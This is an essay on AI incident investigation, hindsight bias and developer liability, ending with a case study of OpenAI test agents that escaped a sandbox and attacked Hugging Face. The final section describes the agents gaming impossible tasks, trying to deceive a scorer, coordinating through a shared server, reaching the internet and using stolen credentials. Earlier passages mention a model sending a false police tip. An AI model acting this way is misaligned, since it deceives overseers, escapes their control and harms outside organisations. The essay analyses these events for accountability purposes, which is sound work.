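The investigators first had to show that the foam was the cause. NASA managers had doubted that something so light could do serious damage. Launch films showed the strike, and a recorder found in Texas showed that the left wing had overheated, starting at the front. The investigators then fired a similar piece of foam at a real wing panel at about the same speed, and it made a hole roughly 40 centimetres across.

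Some of what happened was chance. The investigators could not establish why that piece of foam came off on that flight and wrote that the precise reasons might never be known. The foam would have missed the wing if its path had been slightly different.

Foam loss was already familiar. The shuttle's design rules did not allow any foam to come off, but some had on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable photographs. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off at least six times before. In October 2002 one piece had damaged a booster rocket, but managers did not classify this as a problem they had to solve before the next launch.

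NASA had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter because the shuttle always returned safely. But six safe returns were weak evidence of safety, because even if each loss of foam from that part of the tank had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving all six would be 53% (0.9⁶).

During the flight, engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. To find out whether the photographs could have made a difference, the investigators had NASA work out what it could have done if it had known about the hole early in the flight. NASA concluded that launching another shuttle to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible.

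The investigators also applied something like a substitution test to NASA. Before Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA had kept flying despite repeated damage to the seals that later failed. The same pattern was present in 2003, when most of the people in charge were different, which suggested that replacing individual managers would not solve the problem. The investigators also compared NASA with other organisations handling dangerous technology, including the US Navy's submarine programmes, where safety staff had more independence. They concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

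### Evidence that investigators need after an AI failure

AI has no equivalent of a flight recorder that every developer must install. Volunteers collect reports of AI failures in public databases, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that these databases lack the investigators behind aviation's records. The databases depend largely on what journalists and companies choose to publish.

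*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent could use, and give investigators access to the system itself. In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed but voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. (The Trump administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence".) The advice covers incidents in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set. It also covers near-misses, events that could foreseeably have led to such an incident.

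According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to preserve:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the checkpoints, or copies saved during training
- the test environment and its network logs
- time-stamped logs of the agent's reasoning and actions, which nobody can alter unnoticed
- actions that the agent tried to take but a safeguard blocked

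The checkpoints could show when the behaviour first appeared, and so whether the developer had time to discover it. The blocked actions are potential precursor incidents. If an agent was blocked from reaching the internet 40 times and succeeded on the forty-first attempt, somebody should have treated the earlier attempts as a warning.

These records show mostly what the agent did, so investigators also need the developer's test plans and results, the alerts that staff received, and the reasons for releasing or running the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, likewise recommends tracing the decisions behind a technical failure, as aviation investigators do. It suggests that insurers carry out or encourage such investigations when handling claims. Insurers would have the money and a reason to look closely, although they might prefer to keep the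 results private.

Developers also need to keep records long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic did not detect this until late September. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident left to examine.

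### Reproducing a chance failure

Investigators can rerun an AI model many times, which they cannot do with a plane crash, but they may not reproduce the failure because the model's output is partly random. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, named this as an obstacle to investigating AI incidents. If a failure occurs on average once in 200 runs, investigators who replay the situation 100 times have a 39% chance of seeing it. They would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance.

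The failure rate in replays is more useful than an exact reproduction of the original failure because it shows whether the developer could have found the problem by testing.

| Failure rate in replays | Chance that 100 earlier test runs would have shown at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |

If the model fails in one replay out of 20, a developer that had tested the same situation 100 times would almost certainly have seen the failure, but a developer could have tested conscientiously and never seen a failure that occurs once in 20,000 replays. This comparison assumes the developer should have thought to test that situation, which investigators have to establish separately.

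Replays can also help establish causation. If the agent breaks out in 60 of 1,000 runs without a safeguard and in three of 1,000 with it, the lack of that safeguard was probably a cause of the escape. The federal agencies similarly recommend that developers replay an incident before restarting an agent, to confirm that the improved controls would have caught it.

Some failures are very hard to replay. A website that an agent attacked may have changed since, and a group of agents that exchanged thousands of messages may never repeat the exchange exactly. A model might also recognise the replay as a test and behave better. In these cases the original logs matter more than any experiment.

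### Who can compel a developer to cooperate

A court can order a developer to hand over records, but only after somebody sues. The European Commission can request documents from the makers of the most powerful models. In the United States, critics complain that AI companies largely investigate themselves, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

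The closest American precedent for an independent investigator is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. It examined how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email through a flaw in Microsoft's systems and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

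Since then, researchers and politicians have proposed several replacements. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommends a government agency that could both obtain the information needed to find the cause of an AI incident and order companies to improve their safeguards. Such an agency would not have to repeat the same advice for 18 years, as the NTSB did. However, engineers may be less forthcoming with an agency that can impose expensive changes on their employer.

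In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill closer to the NTSB model. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the bill would create an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence. The board would publish its findings but have no regulatory powers. It would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near-misses.

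Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would place an investigations board within CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, whose reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. A board inside CISA would find it harder than Markey's board to criticise CISA's part in an incident.

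The definition of an incident may matter as much as the investigators' powers. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began in a test.

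At the start of December 2026, these bills were still proposals, and the United States had no AI equivalent of the NTSB. It did have a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Hoefer reports that the task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a Defense Department official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

Congress can also issue subpoenas. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over hacks that their models carried out during testing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the party won majorities in both chambers in November, and that Markey joked online about how many subpoenas it would issue, in reply to someone who wanted televised trials of technology executives.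 Hearings in that spirit may force companies to release documents, but they are unlikely to encourage an engineer to admit a mistake.

### Candour and accountability

People report mistakes more readily when they do not expect punishment, and the aviation industry has learned how dangerous it can be to keep mistakes quiet. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood their instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

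The FAA responded by setting up a confidential system for reporting near-misses. NASA, not the FAA, collects the reports and removes the names. The FAA normally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

An AI developer's staff have similar reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report is as useful for suing or prosecuting the company as for preventing the next incident, because it may show what engineers knew and when. But victims need findings of fault to obtain compensation. Such findings also keep careful developers from losing customers over bad luck, as the earlier adaptation of the Green–Porter model showed.

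The NTSB's rules partly satisfy both needs. Claimants can use the facts from an investigation in court, but not the analysis. Customers and investors can use both the facts and the analysis, and airlines' share prices fall after crashes with causes inside the company, which suggests that they do. The protection is therefore incomplete, because a company that expects to lose business still has a reason to hide its mistakes.

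Applying these rules to AI would raise some new difficulties. Fact and analysis are harder to separate. A failure rate of 60 in 1,000 replays is a fact, but the claim that a competent tester would have discovered it is analysis. Keeping the analysis out of court would also hurt AI claimants more than the families of crash victims, because so few independent experts could repeat the analysis. Evidence is also easier to hide than after a plane crash, because a developer can quietly delete a log.

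For these reasons, the law should protect less of the evidence in AI cases than it might if it simply copied the NTSB's rules. It makes sense to protect interviews, near-miss reports and the investigators' conclusions, since people might otherwise say much less. Logs, model versions and test results exist whether or not anyone is candid, so courts should have full access to them. A developer that destroyed or falsified records should lose all of this protection.

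Railways have broader protection. Under another section of the U.S. Code, accident reports that railway companies themselves file with the government cannot be used in damages suits. An AI developer with this protection could describe its own mistakes more freely. But if the rule also covered logs attached to the report, the developer could prevent victims from using its most damaging evidence by filing it.

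If Congress provides no protection, developers will probably create their own. The National Law Review notes that the federal agencies' advice does not mention legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. The Review suggests that companies put their lawyers in charge of incident investigations where appropriate. A claimant could still demand the underlying logs, but the company might keep its analysis confidential. Other developers would then learn nothing from it, whereas the NTSB publishes its analysis for the whole industry.

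## Hindsight and other errors in judging care afterwards

Jurors and investigators judge a model's release knowing that the model caused harm, which the developer's managers did not know when they approved the release. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two errors that can result. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. Suppose the evidence before release pointed to a 2% chance that an agent would escape from its test environment, and it did. A juror with hindsight bias thinks the developer should have put the chance at 20%. A juror with outcome bias accepts the 2% but still thinks worse of the decision because the agent escaped.

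### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested 76 Stanford students with an imaginary case. The city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to keep an operator on duty in winter, when the river was usually frozen and no ships passed. If ice or debris blocked the river under the bridge, the operator could raise the bridge and prevent a flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under Hand's formula the city should hire an operator only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

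All the students heard the same six witnesses in a recording of about 30 minutes. The river had risen dangerously in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five cases in 40 years. Some students acted as members of a planning committee. The others acted as jurors in a case where the city had gone without an operator and a loose barge had caused a flood that damaged a bakery. The judge told the jurors to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

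24% of the planners would have hired the operator, but 58% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. The jurors also estimated a higher yearly chance of a flood than the planners did.

Some increase in the estimate would have been rational. Suppose someone thought before the first winter that the yearly chance was equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which averages 10%. A flood that winter is three times as likely if the chance is 15% than if it is 5%, so after a flood the average rises to 12.5%. That is now the better estimate, but the city did not have it when it decided.

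The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, without deliberating as a real jury would or being instructed on the burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski add that the planners may have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. Even so, most of the jurors would probably have ruled against a city that decided as most of the planners did.

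### Warnings and professional judges

A third group of students also acted as jurors, but the judge warned them about hindsight. After describing the flood, he told them to consider how events could have turned out differently. Before they decided, he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways the winter could have gone. The warnings made almost no difference, and 56% of this group still held the city liable.

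Kamin and Rachlinski point out that when similar methods worked in earlier experiments, the experimenters made people state reasons why something else might have happened, rather than just asking them to imagine it. They suggest a verdict form that makes jurors write down the alternatives. Timing may also matter, since in a later experiment with two mock cases, a warning given before jurors heard any evidence significantly reduced the bias.

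Legal training does not remove hindsight bias. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) and found that hindsight significantly affected their decisions. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan that found the same bias when judges assessed negligence. Experience in the subject may help more. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (2024), an exploratory study, found the bias in novices but not in experts, and a method for reducing it worked for the novices. AI engineers might also resist the bias better than jurors do, but psychiatric cases alone are not enough evidence for that.

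### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether outcomes affect how people judge a decision even when they know exactly how large the risk was. In one case, a physician decides that a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

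In another experiment, a man could take $200 or gamble on an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They could hardly have thought he knew more about the wheel than they did.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each reading about only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Baron and Hershey had asked eight of their students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no. In the replication, only 44 people said it should not count, and even they rated the successful decisions higher. A judge who tells jurors to ignore the outcome may therefore be asking for something most of them think is wrong.

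Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people would have made the same decision. Agreement was slightly lower after a death than after a success (3.8 against 4.0 on a five-point scale). This is a problem for the substitution test, in which investigators ask whether a competent colleague would have done the same. Engineers who know a release ended badly may be a little too quick to say they would have stopped it.

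Bigus and Georgiou, who study the liability of auditors, report from earlier research that hindsight bias grows with the severity of the harm. Yet severity is often poor evidence of how much care was taken, as Holmström's burglary example showed.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

Outsiders should give the outcome some weight. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision and that courts should consider how much weight it deserves. Baron and Hershey agree that the outcome is relevant when the person judging does not know what the decision maker knew. Outsiders judging an AI developer are usually in this position, so the likelihood ratio of a failure matters to them.

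The mistake is to count the failure twice, first as evidence of carelessness and again when interpreting other evidence. Suppose a failure is three times as likely if the developer was careless, and investigators then find an engineer's ambiguous email about "odd network traffic". Readers who did not know about the failure would have thought such an email 1.5 times as likely at a careless developer as at a careful one. Together, the failure and the email would then raise the probability of carelessness from 50% to 82%. But readers who know about the failure may see the email as an obvious warning and think it six times as likely at a careless developer. That raises the probability to 95%, solely because they interpreted the email differently.

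### Careless decisions that turn out well

Outcome bias also protects careless developers. Baron and Hershey remark that people rarely set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. If 100 developers skip a worthwhile test and five of them have a harmful failure, investigators may examine those five. The other 95 save money, release their models sooner and may conclude that the test was unnecessary. Managers who skipped it may even be promoted for their speed.

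Hindsight can also make caution look foolish. In other versions of the roulette case, the man took the safe $200. The students rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost but only 9.3 if it would have won. A developer's decision to delay a model for more testing may likewise look worse if a competitor releases a similar model and nothing goes wrong.

### What mistaken findings do to incentives

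A developer that expects courts to make mistakes will consider this when deciding how careful to be. Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that uncertainty about the legal standard can lead to too much care or too little. The invented example below has three levels of care and a possible harm of $100 million. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if courts are fairly accurate | Developer's cost if courts are erratic |
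|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Reasonable | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Extra | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The fairly accurate courts hold a developer liable for the harm in 95% of cases if it took basic care, 50% if it took reasonable care and 5% if it took extra care. They misjudge reasonable care half the time because it is on the borderline. Extra care costs $0.8 million more and prevents only $0.5 million of harm, but it cuts the risk of losing in court from 50% to 5%, so the developer takes more care than it should.

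The erratic courts hold the developer liable in 55%, 50% and 45% of cases. Moving from basic to reasonable care prevents $2 million of harm, but it costs the developer $1.5 million and reduces its expected liability by only $1.2 million, so the developer does best with basic care.

Hindsight bias makes courts more likely to blame the developer. If they blamed it in 80% of cases when it had taken reasonable care and in 30% when it had taken extra care, the developer would again choose extra care. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) similarly find that auditors are likely to work too hard on an audit if they expect judges to be biased, and that capping damages or making auditors liable only for gross negligence generally does not prevent this. But if courts blamed the developer after every harm, however much care it had taken, it would bear the total cost to society and choose reasonable care, as under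 strict liability.

Hindsight bias can lead developers to take too much care. This may partly offset the weakness of liability in AI, where many victims never sue and a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns. However, developers will probably add the kind of care that impresses a court, such as refusing harmless questions about medicine, and this may not prevent catastrophes.

*Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (Png, 1986) showed that blaming careful developers weakens deterrence just as clearing careless ones does, because both errors reduce what a developer gains by taking care. In the earlier example of an inquiry, care cut the chance of punishment in each period from 21% to 1%. If the inquiry blamed half, instead of a tenth, of the careful developers that had a failure, care would cut the chance only from 21% to 5%, and each punishment would have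 to be 25% larger to have the same effect.

Hindsight would probably make the inquiry harsher on careless developers too. If the inquiry blamed 90% of them instead of 70%, care would cut the chance of punishment from 27% to 5%, a slightly stronger incentive than without hindsight. But careful developers would be punished five times as often as they would be without hindsight. Png proposed subsidising an activity whose careful participants face mistaken liability, so that they do not abandon it.

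### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Courts cannot correct for hindsight without records of what the developer knew, but the prospect of a lawsuit discourages developers from creating them. Ramakrishnan explains that companies already have commercial reasons not to look for dangers in their products, because bad results can damage their reputation and attract scrutiny. The risk of a lawsuit gives them another reason, because test records can help claimants prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger.

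Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and such a flaw would have a 30% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $6 million. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and removing it would cost $10 million, so testing and any needed repair would cost $3 million on average. The developer should run the test. But if it doesn't, there will be few useful records, and victims might win only one case in five. The developer's expected liability is then $1.2 million, so it saves an average of $1.8 million by not testing.

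The same problem arises in lawsuits over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse for AI, because regulators often push manufacturers of other dangerous products to test them, and no comparable system exists for AI. Society also depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Strict liability would not solve the problem. Evidence of fault would still lead to larger awards, and evidence that the model caused the harm would be even more costly to the developer, which could no longer escape liability by showing that it had taken care.

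Besides extra damages for failing to discover and disclose a harm, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalizing developers that negligently injure someone without having hired competent, independent investigators to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had hired no such investigators, or if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the disaster.

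In the example, the damages would have to be more than two and a half times as high before testing became the cheaper choice, because the penalty applies only when the victim wins, and the missing records make that unlikely. Requiring developers to hire outside investigators is more promising in this respect, since a court can easily check whether they did. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability would be enough, so he also wants a law that requires developers to investigate their risks and gives independent parties the power to check, before harm occurs, that they are doing so.

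### Risk estimates dated before release

Before release, a developer could record how likely it thinks each serious failure is, what evidence it used, and which precautions it rejected because of their cost. It could give a copy to an outside organisation so that nobody could alter the record later. After a failure, investigators could judge whether the developer's estimate was reasonable given the evidence, and whether the developer acted on it, without having to reconstruct the estimate from memory. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing expected failure rates, which would also let outsiders compare the number of failures with the developer's predictions.

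A developer might record estimates that are too low, but this becomes apparent over time. If it gives a 2% chance of serious failure for each of 50 releases, it should expect one failure. Four or more would occur less than 2% of the time if its estimates were right and the failures were independent. An outside evaluator could also estimate the risk before a release. If the evaluator's figure were 10% and the developer's 0.5%, the developer would have to explain the difference while it could still delay the release.

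High estimates would help claimants, so developers have the same reason to avoid making estimates as they have to avoid testing. The law would probably have to require them. Dated estimates also appear to be untested as a remedy for hindsight in AI cases, and Baron and Hershey's results suggest they would only partly work. Their students knew that the operation killed 8% of patients but still rated the decision lower when the man died. A dated estimate can stop people from exaggerating how likely the failure was, but it can't stop them from holding the bad result against the developer.

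### Reviewers who do not know the outcome

Another remedy is to ask reviewers for their opinion before they learn what happened. They would read the test results, warnings and deadlines that the developer had before release, and record whether they would have released the model. They would then learn of the failure, which is also evidence, and decide how much it should change their view.

The best evidence that hiding the outcome would change how people judge care comes from Kamin and Rachlinski's study, where planners who didn't know about the flood were much less likely to demand the precaution than people who did. Hiding the outcome would be difficult in court. Judges sometimes split a trial so that jurors decide on liability before they consider damages, but Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no court that had split one to hide the outcome. Jurors would also guess from the existence of a trial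 that something had gone wrong.

An investigative agency could more easily hide the outcome from reviewers. It could remove the names from the file and mix it with files from releases that ended well, so that reviewers could not assume there had been a failure. Someone would still have to choose the documents, and a person who knows about the failure may pick the ones that seem to predict it. A fixed rule, such as including everything the release committee received in its last month, would reduce this risk. Reviewers would probably still recognise a famous failure.

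Investigators can also use the files from successful releases for comparison. Suppose eight of ten developers with a harmful failure had shortened their testing, but so had 80 of 100 developers without one. Shorter testing then does not distinguish the developers that failed. It may still have been unreasonable, because the whole industry may have been careless.

There is some indirect evidence that such comparisons reduce outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's study, students rated both the successful and the fatal version of each decision, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. Their ratings of the physician's bypass decision differed by 0.9 points between the two versions. In the replication, where each person saw only one version, the difference was 1.36 points. The two groups of participants differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

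Examining successful releases would also make it harder for careless developers to go unnoticed. If 20 of 100 developers are careless and an agency examines ten at random, it has about a 90% chance of picking at least one careless developer, even if none of them has had a failure yet.

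## The attack on Hugging Face as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few AI failures have such a full public record. OpenAI published a detailed timeline, outside researchers read the agents' messages to one another, Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion, and California sued. The record is full enough to try out the tests from the earlier sections on this case.

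The agents escaped from an internal test, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Outsiders therefore have to judge how OpenAI confined and monitored its agents and responded to warnings, rather than whether it should have released the model.

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

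Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the weakness they were assigned could not give them access to the secret data. While looking for a way to cheat, some of them noticed that all the agents installed software from the same server and could leave messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

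Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret data without doing the task. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the data.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the software server. Two days later, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's own systems, and about 700 eventually joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging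 Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the tests.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

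The two August reports confirm each other less than they might appear to. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI supplied their data, set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential information. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that it made errors. Most importantly, they agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards or its response. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but nearly all the public detail about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI.

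### California's case for fault

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves, and knew that they behaved unpredictably and sometimes deceptively, yet removed their safeguards for testing. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight.

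According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. California treats this as a sign of serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI, and the investigation found Hugging Face credentials the next day. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that the credentials matched its own case. The alert logs and the messages between the two companies would show which account is right. On either account, OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack, which had ended six days before the alert.

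California also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, and notes that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

The suit makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, but none for negligence. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the claim under it covers the allegedly misleading statements about safety and the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Public nuisance means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the state will argue that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social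 value. PPC Land (2026) reported that a suit Florida filed against OpenAI in June over ChatGPT does include negligence.

California could therefore win without a court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care. A misleading promise can be unfair competition even if the testing was sensible. The nuisance claim is closer to the question of care, because deciding it means weighing the danger of an activity against its value, which resembles Hand's comparison of risk and burden.

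The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, to take the profits from any misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. It might instead count misleading statements or the people who received them, which could produce a far larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices is probably a greater threat than the penalties.

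In mid-November the case was still at the stage of allegations, and no court had ruled on either claim.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its statement, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), also points to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

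Its technical report contains a fuller defence. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to test the models without their usual safeguards, since otherwise it would not have known what they could do. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in software made by another company, JFrog. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

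Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hardly anyone claims it did, and a company can be careless without meaning harm.

The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted documents, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state asked for a dated list of incidents and offered to keep it confidential, and OpenAI still refused, outsiders would have some reason to think the list is damaging. The written requests and replies would show whether that happened.

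### Would a careful developer have had such a failure?

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that other laboratories have the same problem. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have found that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases at large AI companies of agents escaping from tests, fabricating results or doing things that their users did not want. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

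Similar failures at several companies could have at least three explanations. The problem may be so hard that even careful developers fail to solve it. The developers may all be skipping the same worthwhile precaution. Or a contractor that several of them use may have made a mistake.

Anthropic's incidents are only partly comparable. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes them to misconfigured evaluations. If somebody left a test connected to the internet, the incident is evidence of a setup error, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to confine an agent in a properly closed test. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break through controls that were at least partly working.

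OpenAI ran the tests in its own research environment, so a shared contractor does not explain the attack on Hugging Face. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described incidents involving the testing contractor Irregular and the UK institute as separate. The flaws in JFrog's software are a better example of a shared difficulty, since any developer using that software could have been exposed to them.

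That leaves shared difficulty and shared carelessness, and a count of incidents is not enough to tell them apart. The problem would look hard if developers that monitored their research agents closely had as many escapes as those that did not, but if the closely monitored agents rarely escaped, the other developers would look careless. To make this comparison, outsiders would need each developer's incident log, the number of agents it ran and a description of its monitoring. OpenAI may not be the only target. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

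To interpret OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control, outsiders would also need to know how many runs it covers. OpenAI says it has searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour, so it may have found incidents that a less diligent company would have missed. The 700 agents in the attack should not count as 700 separate failures, because they used the same message board and stolen credentials.

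OpenAI's defence also works better for the agents exceeding their limits than for the scale and length of the attack. Every laboratory has identified the first problem, but OpenAI itself calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The problem laboratories share therefore doesn't include hundreds of agents attacking another company for more than two days before anyone stops them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 80% of careful developers and 95% of careless ones have an agent escape from a test in a given year. An escape then raises the probability of carelessness only from 50% to 54%. If 3% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones have an escape that grows into a long attack unnoticed, such an attack raises the probability to 87%.

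### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's timeline shows that agents first left a message for one another on the software server on 12 May. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. The table lists what OpenAI says its staff noticed before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
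| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the server, which had crashed the night before | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used |

OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, brought a rebuilt server online and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

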